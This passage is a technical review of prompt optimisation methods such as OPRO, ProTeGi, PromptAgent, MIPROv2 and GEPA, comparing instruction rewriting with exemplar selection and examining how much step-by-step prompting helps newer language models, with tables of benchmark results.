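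Tang and colleagues also tested five scorer models on four BIG-Bench Hard tasks (Navigate, Movie Recommendation, Object Counting and Word Sorting), with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the optimiser model. OPRO beat the trigger in all ten combinations of scorer and optimiser, by between 0.4 and 10.9 points. With GPT-4 as the scorer, the trigger scored 73.6% and OPRO 75.1% or 76.7%, depending on the optimiser. These tasks are a favourable sample for OPRO, because it had gained at least 9 points over the trigger on each of them with PaLM 2-L.

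On a newer model, OPRO can look excellent or mediocre depending on the baseline. In *ZERA*, Yi, Khang and Park (2025) ran it on Llama 3.1 70B, where it scored 89.2% on 500 GSM8K problems, 55 points above the 34.1% from their minimal prompt. But they also cite the 95.1% that the model's makers reported with eight reasoning exemplars. Although the two tests used different set-ups, there is no sign that OPRO's search found anything better than reasoning exemplars, a method from 2022.

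The 34.1% probably understates the model's arithmetic ability. With the same kind of minimal prompt, Yi and colleagues got 92.1% from Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size. The score may be low because the model answered without writing out its steps, or because the scoring program could not read some of its answers.

Similar doubts apply to the wording effects that *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) found on Llama 3.3 70B. Its best unoptimised prompt scored 43.8% on GSM8K, and EvoPrompt's close paraphrase of that prompt scored 53.8%. Another close paraphrase scored 37.6% in the *promptolution* experiments. All three prompts told the model to put its answer between two markers, where the program looked for it. Scores this low, from a model released after one that reached 95.1%, suggest that many correct solutions were not counted as correct.

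*Optimization before Evaluation* gives a GSM8K example of this kind of error. The model correctly answered 91 but also mentioned 10 in its last sentence. The program took the last number as the answer and marked the reply wrong. The optimised prompt ended by telling the model to highlight its final answer at the end. The new reply had only one number in its last sentence, and the program marked it correct.

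## Rewriting the instruction or choosing the examples: an equal-budget comparison

APE, EvoPrompt and OPRO mainly search for a better instruction. Wan and colleagues tested whether the same effort improves accuracy more when used to choose examples. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, PaLM 2 averaged 60.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. The best optimised instruction raised this to 68.1%, while keeping the original instruction and adding three well-chosen examples raised it to 72.9%. However, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* later found that examples no longer help recent models with mathematics.

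### Four instruction optimisers with the same budget

Wan and colleagues started APE, OPRO, ProTeGi and PromptAgent from the trigger and gave each 32 prompt evaluations on the validation questions. Unlike APE and OPRO, ProTeGi and PromptAgent use the questions that the scorer model got wrong.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi. An optimiser model reads the current instruction and a few wrong answers, then writes a critique of the instruction. It edits the instruction to fix those faults and paraphrases the result to produce more candidates. The program keeps the best few and repeats the process on each. In the original tests on four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, ProTeGi improved the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. That figure is probably too high, because it uses the best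 test score among the final candidates.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PromptAgent*, used similar critiques but arranged the prompts in a tree, where each branch is an edit that answers one critique. The program follows promising branches to the end of the tree, adds new edits there, and uses their scores to update its estimates for the earlier branches. It picks the branch with the highest value of

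$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here Q is the branch's estimated value, n is how many times the program has tried the branch, N is how many times it has visited the prompt the branch comes from, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches the program has rarely tried, so the search can go back to an edit it passed over earlier.

In PromptAgent's own tests on six reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, its instructions averaged 80.2%, compared with 58.1% for the trigger, 69.0% for APE and 70.7% for Suzgun and colleagues' hand-written reasoning exemplars. The gains partly carried over to other models. Over twelve tasks, the instructions written for GPT-3.5 scored 83.9% on GPT-4, compared with 75.9% for ordinary human instructions, and 44.1% on PaLM 2, compared with 39.2%.

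In Wan and colleagues' comparison, PromptAgent beat the trigger by only 5 points, but that comparison used more tasks and different models. Its budget also suits methods that improve quickly. OPRO ran for four rounds of eight new instructions instead of its default 200 rounds. The ranking of the four optimisers therefore applies to short searches.

### Reusing the model's own correct answers

While an instruction optimiser tests candidate instructions, the scorer model generates reasoning for many of the labelled questions. Wan and colleagues kept the replies that ended in the correct answer and used them as reasoning exemplars. This required no hand-written steps and no labels beyond those the optimiser already used.

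They compared six ways of choosing exemplars from these replies. All but the last put three exemplars in the prompt.

- **Random:** any three correct replies.
- **Nearest:** the three whose questions most resemble the new question, so the exemplars change from question to question.
- **Diverse:** replies from the centres of different clusters of similar questions.
- **Random search:** the best of 32 random sets of three, judged by accuracy on the validation questions.
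- **Mutation:** a search that starts with eight random sets, then repeatedly swaps one exemplar in the best set so far, for 32 evaluations in all.
- **All:** every correct reply, which Wan and colleagues tried only on Gemini 1.5 Flash because it accepts very long prompts.

Random search and mutation use as many evaluations as an instruction optimiser but don't need an optimiser model, since they only rearrange text that the scorer model has already generated.

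### Average scores for each pairing

The first table gives PaLM 2's average held-out accuracy over 26 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting versions of a task with three, five and seven objects separately.

| Instruction | No exemplars (%) | Random (%) | Nearest (%) | Diverse (%) | Random search (%) | Mutation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 60.3 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| APE | 65.0 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
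| ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| PromptAgent | 65.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| OPRO | 63.0 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 73.1 |

Without exemplars, the optimised instructions beat the trigger by 2.7 to 7.8 points. The tasks have about 5,000 test questions in total, so if two prompts produce different results on 20% of them, a gap of about 1.2 points is statistically significant. All four gains are larger than that, though a second search might find a better or worse instruction.

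Adding three random exemplars raised the trigger's score by 6.6 points, above every optimised instruction without exemplars except ProTeGi's. With exemplars chosen by mutation, the trigger beat ProTeGi's instruction without exemplars by 4.8 points.

The trigger's lead over ProTeGi with random exemplars is less secure. It was 2.1 points with mutation but only 0.4 with random search. When Wan and colleagues halved the exemplar search to 16 evaluations, the lead was 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the method. The leads of less than one point could easily be chance, but matching ProTeGi with half the evaluations is still a good result for a prompt with an unoptimised instruction.

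Adding more exemplars was no substitute for choosing them well. With the trigger, 20 random exemplars scored 66.9%, the same as three. Choosing similar or varied questions did no better than choosing at random.

The second table shows the same test on two Gemini models.

| Model and instruction | No exemplars (%) | Random (%) | Nearest (%) | Diverse (%) | All (%) | Random search (%) | Mutation (%) |
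|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, trigger | 63.1 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 67.8 | – | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, ProTeGi | 65.9 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 | – | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, trigger | 75.1 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, APE | 77.5 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, ProTeGi | 80.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

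On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the trigger with searched exemplars beat ProTeGi with random ones by 3 points. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the newest model in the comparison, the trigger tied with ProTeGi when its exemplars were chosen by mutation and led by 0.9 points when they were chosen by random search. Each kind of optimisation also improved on the trigger by less on this model when the other was already in use. For example, with exemplars chosen by mutation, ProTeGi's instruction beat the trigger by 2.1 points, compared with 4.4 on PaLM 2.

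Wan and colleagues also tested MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. On PaLM 2, ProTeGi's instructions beat the trigger by 4 points without exemplars, but the trigger was 1.2 points ahead when both had random exemplars. MMLU has few validation questions per subject, and ProTeGi's gains on those questions often did not carry over to the test questions. With only 5 or 10 validation questions per task on BIG-Bench Hard, ProTeGi did no better than the trigger, while exemplar search lost little accuracy.

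### Why the choice of exemplars matters

Some exemplars contain a pattern that the model can copy. In Web of Lies, each person says whether the previous one lies, and the question is whether the last person tells the truth. PaLM 2 scored 55.5% with the trigger, little better than guessing, and 97.5% with exemplars found by random search. These exemplars state whether each person tells the truth, one after another, in sentences such as "So Antwan tells the truth". ProTeGi's instruction also included going through the people one by one, but the model scored 82.0% with it. In one reply, the model concluded that a person was lying because she contradicted someone it had already identified as a liar.

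Exemplars can also stop a model from writing out its reasoning. In the Snarks task, the model has to pick which of two statements is sarcastic. PaLM 2 scored 73% with one of APE's instructions, "We should move forward in stages". The best exemplars under that instruction gave the answer with no steps, and PaLM 2 did the same and scored 87%. Exemplar search can therefore avoid the trigger's weakness on tasks that need a quick judgement.

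The instruction still matters, because it shapes the replies that become exemplars. On Tracking Seven Shuffled Objects, PaLM 2 scored 38.0% with APE's instruction alone, 43.0% with the trigger and mutated exemplars, and 86.0% with APE's instruction and mutated exemplars. The search using APE's instruction had found replies that restate what the two people in each swap hold before and after it.

### Splitting one budget between both

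The highest scores in both tables came from optimising the instruction and then the exemplars, which takes 64 evaluations. To check whether the extra evaluations explained the gain, Wan and colleagues split a total of 32 evaluations between ProTeGi and mutation.

| Evaluations for instruction + exemplars | PaLM 2 (%) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 + 0, with random exemplars | 70.8 | 72.7 |
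| 16 + 16 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| 8 + 24 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| 0 + 32, with the trigger | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| 32 + 32, double budget | 77.3 | 79.0 |

Every split of the budget between instructions and exemplars beat spending it all on one of them, and the best split scored within a point of optimising with twice the budget. On selected tasks, optimising the exemplars first gave similar results. Later optimisers such as MIPROv2 search for instructions and exemplars together.

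Wan and colleagues also compared a simple two-stage search with Promptbreeder, which can evolve both the instruction and the examples, on four tasks with PaLM 2. The two-stage search averaged 87.5% using 100 evaluations, and Promptbreeder averaged 87.1% using 240. With 200 test questions per task, the differences on individual tasks could each be due to chance.

### Exemplars hidden inside instructions

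Some optimised instructions already contained exemplars. In ProTeGi, the optimiser model is given questions that the scorer model got wrong, and it sometimes copied them into the new instruction. ProTeGi's best instruction for Hyperbaton, the task on adjective order, included a list of rules and several solved questions. One of these still had the label "Prediction: b", left over from the record of a wrong answer.

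The full instruction scored 84.5%. Wan and colleagues then tested its parts separately. The solved questions alone scored 80.5%, and the rest of the instruction scored 71.0%. The trigger had scored 55.5%, so the rules also helped, but less than the solved questions.

In other cases, the whole "instruction" was an example. One for Multi-Step Arithmetic was a worked solution of the equation 2(x + 3) − 5 = 15, although the task has no unknowns to solve for. It scored 74.5%, while the trigger scored 38.0%. Such gains may therefore come from including an example, even when they are credited to better wording.

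### Exemplars in mathematics on newer models

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* covers GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The researchers measured what exemplars added to this instruction, much as Wan and colleagues measured what exemplars added to the trigger.

The prompt without exemplars did best on GSM8K once the researchers scored the boxed number in each reply. The scoring program had at first taken the last number as the answer, which was not always the boxed one. Exemplars seemed to help under that scoring because they led the model to end its replies in a form that the program could read.

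They then tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars, including at random, by similarity and by number of reasoning steps. On strong recent models such as Qwen2.5 72B, none reliably beat the prompt without exemplars, and almost all did worse on MATH. The few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, or three problems. Solutions written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better as exemplars than the usual ones, but rarely beat using none.

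The average scores don't show how often results on individual problems changed. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 92 problems wrong only without exemplars and 91 wrong only with them. The two prompts therefore led to different results on 14% of the problems, so a gap in accuracy would need to be about 2 points to be significant.

Older and weaker models such as Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B did score considerably higher with exemplars. With Qwen2.5 72B, replacing half the words in the exemplars with "XXX" made little difference, which suggests that the model was hardly using their content.

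### Can both findings be right?

Wan and colleagues used the model's own replies as exemplars, while *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* mostly used solutions supplied with the datasets. Pushkin and colleagues tested both kinds on GSM8K, choosing eight exemplars at random and averaging over ten runs. The scores below come from their method of extracting the answer with a second call to the model.

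| Model | Trigger, no exemplars (%) | Dataset solutions (%) | Model's own correct replies under the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model | 86.1 | 73.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 |

Using dataset solutions as exemplars lowered every score, by as much as 13 points for Mathstral. Using the model's own replies avoided this loss but barely improved on the trigger alone. With sixteen of these replies, Llama 3.1 8B gained 3 points, reaching 84.4%, while the other two models still gained less than a point or lost slightly. The source of the exemplars therefore explains why they can lower scores, but not why they helped so much on BIG-Bench Hard.

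The tasks probably explain more. On Multi-Step Arithmetic, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.5% with the trigger alone and between 91.5% and 95.5% with exemplars, depending on the selection method. With only 200 questions, even a four-point gain could be due to chance. So in mathematics, Wan and colleagues' results on their newest model agree with the later finding.

Their gains on that model came largely from other kinds of task. With random search, three of the 26 tasks (Disambiguation QA, Geometric Shapes and Word Sorting) accounted for almost two-fifths of the average gain. On Disambiguation QA, the trigger scored 33.5%, about what random guessing among three options would score, and the exemplars raised this to 65.0%. One of the options is that the pronoun is ambiguous, and exemplars can show when the dataset treats a pronoun that way, whereas grade-school word problems have no such hidden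 convention.

Answer format may also account for part of the gain. Wan and colleagues' program looked for the answer between two tags, and every exemplar showed those tags. On PaLM 2, random exemplars added 6.6 points to the trigger's score, and choosing exemplars by mutation added another 6.0. Format can hardly explain the second gain, because random exemplars show the tags as well as chosen ones do.

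The age of the model also matters. The best exemplars added 12.6 points to the trigger's score on PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but 8.2 on the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash. Exemplars can even harm reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), three worked solutions lowered their scores by 4 to 8 points on GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, and by up to 35 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

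Neither team searched over a recent model's own replies on both mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard. That experiment would separate these explanations, because only such a search could show whether well-chosen replies help where random ones do not.

Recent models can still learn from examples when the prompt leaves out something they need. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on predicting a position in a hidden network of words. The system prompt asked them only to complete the pattern, without explanation. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of solved examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32.

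## What asking for step-by-step reasoning adds in newer models

In newer models, the gain from asking for written steps depends mainly on the task and on what the model does without being asked. On GSM8K, asking for steps raises Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 67 points over asking for an immediate answer, but by only 14 over giving the question with no instruction. On commonsense questions, the average gain over immediate answers is about one point.

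### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested the common belief that written steps help with nearly every kind of reasoning. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared direct answering with chain of thought on the same model and dataset, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts of either kind, they kept the best of each, so direct answering was not at a disadvantage.

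The average gain in these papers was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across the other categories, which ranged from translation to commonsense questions, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The largest gain outside the top three categories was on BIG-Bench Hard, which the team classed as mixed but which contains many algorithmic tasks.

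Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The table gives averages over the models for prompts without exemplars.

| Type of task | Example | Direct answering (%) | Written steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
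| Knowledge | MMLU | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The mathematics average includes GPQA, whose science questions have four options each. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt, which is about the score expected from guessing. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics is about 37 points, and on GSM8K alone it is 52.

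Some of the small gains in the last three rows are more than noise. Of the 182 combinations of model and dataset in those rows, 59 showed a significant gain under a strict test that corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly half of the 59 were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

The exact wording mattered little. In the team's tests on Llama 3.1 8B over seven datasets, average accuracy was nearly the same with the original trigger and with one each from the Plan-and-Solve, APE and OPRO papers, and none of the four was consistently ahead. The phrases that had beaten "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002 or PaLM 2-L therefore lost most of their advantage on this newer model.

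### The equals sign on MMLU

To find out why MMLU scores rose, Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. About one question in ten was in the equals-sign group. This group accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points GPT-4o gained, which works out to a gain of about 23 points on those questions and 2 points on the rest.

Questions with an equals sign accounted for 94% of the gain for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, but only 10% for Llama 2 7B. The median over the 14 models was about 62%. The pattern was stronger on MMLU-Pro, where roughly 40% of the questions had an equals sign, and these accounted for about 80% or more of the gain for all but one model.

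The equals sign is less useful for predicting a gain from step-by-step reasoning than for explaining one afterwards, because it may appear only in the model's reply. Someone deciding whether to ask for steps would have to guess from the question whether it needs a calculation.

Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models first wrote a short Python program for each GSM8K problem, then found the answer in one of three ways. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those on GSM8K-Hard, a version of the dataset with larger numbers.

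| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| Program, then an immediate answer | 19.6 | 5.5 |
| Program, then written steps | 78.7 | 32.4 |
| Program, run by a Python interpreter | 80.3 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.4 | 32.4 |

A plan added almost nothing unless the model also worked through it. This fits the theory that written steps help with work that must happen in sequence. It may also explain why they do little for questions about everyday knowledge, which require hardly any calculation.

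### Twenty-five attempts at each question

By 2025, many models had been trained to reason without being asked. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested eight models from that period on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and another told it to "Think step by step."

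The team measured average accuracy and counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts, in at least 90% of them (23 attempts) and in at least 51% (13 attempts). The table shows the change from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Average accuracy (points) | Questions right in all 25 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
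| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4, not significant | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro became more accurate on average, yet it answered 34 fewer questions correctly every time. Both can happen because a long run of correct answers is very sensitive to occasional mistakes. Suppose a model that answers directly always gets an easy question right and gets a hard one right 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. With written steps, it gets the easy question right 95% of the time and the hard one 60% of the time, so its average rises to 77.5%. But its chance of getting the easy question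 right 25 times in a row is now

$$0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$$

and it will almost never do so on the hard one. Meincke and colleagues similarly found that written steps could cause occasional errors on questions a model would otherwise get right. A likely reason is that each attempt produces a different chain of thought, and any of these can contain a slip.

Which score matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a question once benefits from higher average accuracy, while a company that runs the same check thousands of times may prefer a model that is reliable on the easy cases.

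For the reasoning models, the direct prompt removed only the explanation in the reply. These models still reasoned before replying, so the gains of about 3 points measure what asking for steps adds to that reasoning. Three points is only about six of the 198 questions. Asking for steps also made these models take 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20% to 80%. For the ordinary models, it added 5 to 15 seconds, an increase of 35% to 600%.

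### Questions that a prompt repairs and breaks

Even with one attempt per question, an average can hide changes in both directions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, counted the questions that a new prompt repaired, R, and those that it broke, H. On n questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{R - H}{n}$$

One study compared reasoning prompts with one another on 120 problems from GSM8K and MATH. The baseline was an instruction to think step by step. The other prompts included Chain of Draft, an instruction to write steps of at most five words, and Key-Step Draft.

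| Model | New prompt | Correct answers | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini Reasoning 3.8B | Chain of Draft | 83 → 98 | 20 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chain of Draft | 69 → 60 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chain of Draft | 88 → 56 | 5 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Key-Step Draft | 88 → 88 | 10 | 10 |

Chain of Draft helped one model and badly hurt another. Key-Step Draft changed Qwen2.5 7B's result on 20 questions, although it appeared to have no effect.

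In theory, choosing a prompt for each question could recover some of these losses. Qwen2.5 7B solved 72.6% of 500 MATH problems with its best single prompt, and 86.0% with at least one of six prompts. That difference is an upper limit on the gain, because a program would have to pick the right prompt without knowing the answer. Six attempts are also more likely than one to include a lucky correct answer.

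Zhang and Zhang traced much of the benefit of brevity on Phi to its reply length limit. They gave it 60 problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, asking first for full reasoning and then for at most three short lines. The shorter format raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 40. In 12 of the 14 problems it fixed, the full reasoning had hit the limit and the shorter reply had not.

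On 60 new problems, the short version raised the score from 37 to 45. When one author checked which answers Phi had given as final, the gain was smaller, from 44 to 48, and could be chance. In another run, keeping the full reasoning but reserving 128 tokens for the answer raised the score from 38 to 50. Phi's reasoning had often been good enough but had left no room for an answer. A prompt optimiser working under a tight token limit could therefore favour a prompt that merely makes replies shorter.

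Direct answering can also beat chain of thought on some tasks even when chain of thought has the higher average accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), written steps raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% on Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered it on some of the tasks. Adjusting the model's internal state once, just before it began a short reply, raised accuracy to 85% and 86% with about a tenth of the tokens.

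This result suggests that these models often don't need a long written solution to reach the right answer. The method is not a practical substitute for a prompt, though, because the adjustment for each question came from states that had already led to right and wrong answers to that question.

### Small code models

Asking for steps can be a clear mistake with small coding models. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) compared results on programming problems with and without the comment "Think step by step" before each problem. They tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, and versions trained further to follow instructions. The table gives results for the Qwen2.5-Coder models on HumanEval's 164 problems.

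| Parameters | Base model, without → with the comment (%) | Instruction-trained model, without → with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.8 → 23.2 | 64.6 → 49.4 |
| 7 billion | 17.7 → 34.1 | 84.1 → 83.5 |
| 14 billion | 15.9 → 44.5 | 84.1 → 86.6 |

The smallest instruction-trained model lost 15 points, far more than chance would explain. It also lost 3.6 points on MBPP, a set of 500 Python problems. The larger versions and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B did not show this loss, so small size alone does not cause it.

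The length limit, here 512 tokens, is again part of the explanation. The comment lengthened the small model's average reply from 227 to 339 tokens and raised the share of replies cut off from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the cut-off programs worked. But those extra failures can account for at most about 8 of the 15 points, and the programs the model finished also failed more often. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the instruction-trained model takes the comment as a request for an explanation, which then interferes with the code.

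### Three different baselines

A reported gain from written steps may use any of three baselines:

- **Forced direct answering:** the experimenter begins the answer for the model and stops it a few tokens later, so it has no room to reason.
- **Default behaviour:** the model receives only the question and may write steps if its training has taught it to.
- **An explicit trigger:** the prompt adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". This is the baseline for a new reasoning prompt that is meant to improve on the phrase.

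Many researchers ask the model for only the answer, which falls somewhere between the first two because the model may ignore the request. Sprague and colleagues did this but checked that the answer came almost at once, typically within the first 60 characters, so their baseline is close to forced direct answering.

Pushkin and colleagues measured the other two on GSM8K.

| Model | Default behaviour (%) | Trigger (%) | Gain (points) |
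|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.3 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 2.3 |

In Sprague and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5% when answering directly and 85.4% when writing out its steps. The phrase seems to add 67 points in this comparison but only 14 in the other, and the set-ups didn't differ enough to explain that gap. Most of the larger gain comes from letting the model reason at all, which it often does without being asked.

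The trigger still helps Llama because it can change the order of the reply. In one example from Pushkin and colleagues, Llama answered a problem about mixing fruit drinks by first giving a wrong answer, 16 litres. It then calculated the correct 15 litres, but kept reasoning and ended at 16 again. Mathstral, the mathematics model, worked through the steps first and answered correctly.

The gains of 2.3 points for the other two models are small but probably real. They would be statistically significant if the two prompts led to different results on 14% of the problems, as two other prompts did on Llama 3.1 8B.

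Requests for a direct answer vary in how well they work. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its baseline. They tried six wordings on GSM8K with 29 open models. The models always wrote more than 16 tokens when given no instruction about showing work, and still did so a third of the time under the strictest ban on showing work. Accuracy with forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six.

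The share of long answers gives a rough way to convert one gain into another. Suppose long answers are as accurate as a chain of thought, and short ones only as accurate as forced answers. If w is the share of long answers, C the accuracy with chain of thought and F the accuracy with forced answers, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1 - w)(C - F)$$

For Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics, w was 79% and the gain over forced answers was 16.0 points. From these, the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers, close to the measured 2.7. Calculating w requires only the lengths of the replies, but C and F still require an answer key. The formula failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where long replies were often just long names.

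The choice of baseline can also change which models seem to benefit most. In about one pair of models in five, the model that gained more over requested answers gained less over forced ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, larger models gained more than smaller ones in seven of eight model families when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. Claims that chain of thought helps either large or small models most may therefore partly reflect how the experimenters obtained the direct answers.

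The default and the trigger are more useful baselines for a prompt optimiser than a prompt that asks for a direct answer. An optimiser that starts from "Give only the final answer" could gain many points on mathematics just by deleting that instruction. Meincke and colleagues warn that asking for a direct answer can lower accuracy by preventing reasoning the model would otherwise have done.

### What model makers advise

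OpenAI's advice has moved away from asking for steps. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users to avoid the phrase "think step by step" with its o-series reasoning models, which include o3-mini and o4-mini, because training had already taught the models to reason this way. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, its ordinary GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the desired result and let the model choose how to reach it. It also advises developers to reduce or remove detailed step-by-step guidance unless the product requires a particular process. This advice is more about long lists of instructions than about a short phrase like "Let's think step by step", but it is consistent with the small and mixed effects that Meincke and colleagues found on reasoning models.

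Developers can now use a setting to control how much a model reasons. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra as an example, describes an effort setting whose values can run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. At higher effort, the model reasons more before it answers, which takes more time and tokens. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. On those models, an experimenter who wants a direct answer has to request it or begin the reply for the model.

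## Optimisers that read their own failures: GEPA and MIPROv2

A prompt can also help a newer model by supplying information it lacks, such as the rules of a task. The optimiser GEPA looks for that information in the model's failed attempts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, using a program that already made the model reason before answering. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 49.3% to 59.3%, compared with 51.3% for an older optimiser, MIPROv2. But in a later test with a different model, GEPA did not improve the score on the same problems.

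### How MIPROv2 combines instructions and exemplars

MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, a toolkit for building programs out of calls to language models. A developer names the inputs and outputs of each step, and DSPy turns them into a prompt such as "Given the fields `question`, `summary_1`, produce the fields `query`." A program can have several steps, each with its own prompt. With the settings that Agrawal and colleagues used, MIPROv2 works like this:

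1. It runs the program on training questions and saves successful runs as exemplars, in 18 sets.
2. It generates 18 candidate instructions for each step of the program.
3. It scores one combination of instructions and exemplars, uses the result to choose the next combination, and repeats.
4. It checks the most promising combinations on validation questions and returns the best.

A program with one step has 18 × 18 = 324 possible combinations, and a program with two steps has about 105,000. MIPROv2 tests only some of them. It selects these with a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a statistical method that favours choices found more often in high-scoring combinations than in low-scoring ones.

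As in Wan and colleagues' experiments, the exemplars are the model's own successful replies. The search in step 3 uses only scores, so it has no information about why an answer was wrong.

### How GEPA works

GEPA changes only the instructions and adds no separate exemplars. It starts with a pool that contains just the seed prompt.

1. The program picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training questions.
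2. It records the model's reasoning, any use of tools, the answers and the scores. It also collects written feedback, such as a list of documents that a search missed or a compiler's error message.
3. A language model receives this record with the current instruction and writes a new instruction. If the program has several steps, GEPA revises one step at a time.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same three questions. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and the program scores it on all the validation questions.
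5. When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

ProTeGi and PromptAgent also revised instructions using wrong answers. GEPA uses a fuller record of each attempt and a different rule for choosing which prompt to revise. It keeps every prompt that scores highest, or ties for highest, on at least one validation question, then removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every question.

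Suppose prompt A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA drops B because A solves everything B does. It keeps C, despite C's low average score, because C may contain a useful idea that A lacks. A leads on three questions and C on one, so GEPA has a 75% chance of choosing A to revise and a 25% chance of choosing C.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model. GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the seed prompt, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average score and 5.1 for keeping the best four prompts.

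The three-question test in step 4 is a weak filter. If two prompts each have a 50% chance of solving any question, the new one will beat the old one about a third of the time by luck. Separating better prompts from lucky ones therefore depends mostly on the validation set, which had only 45 problems for AIME.

### Scores on six tasks

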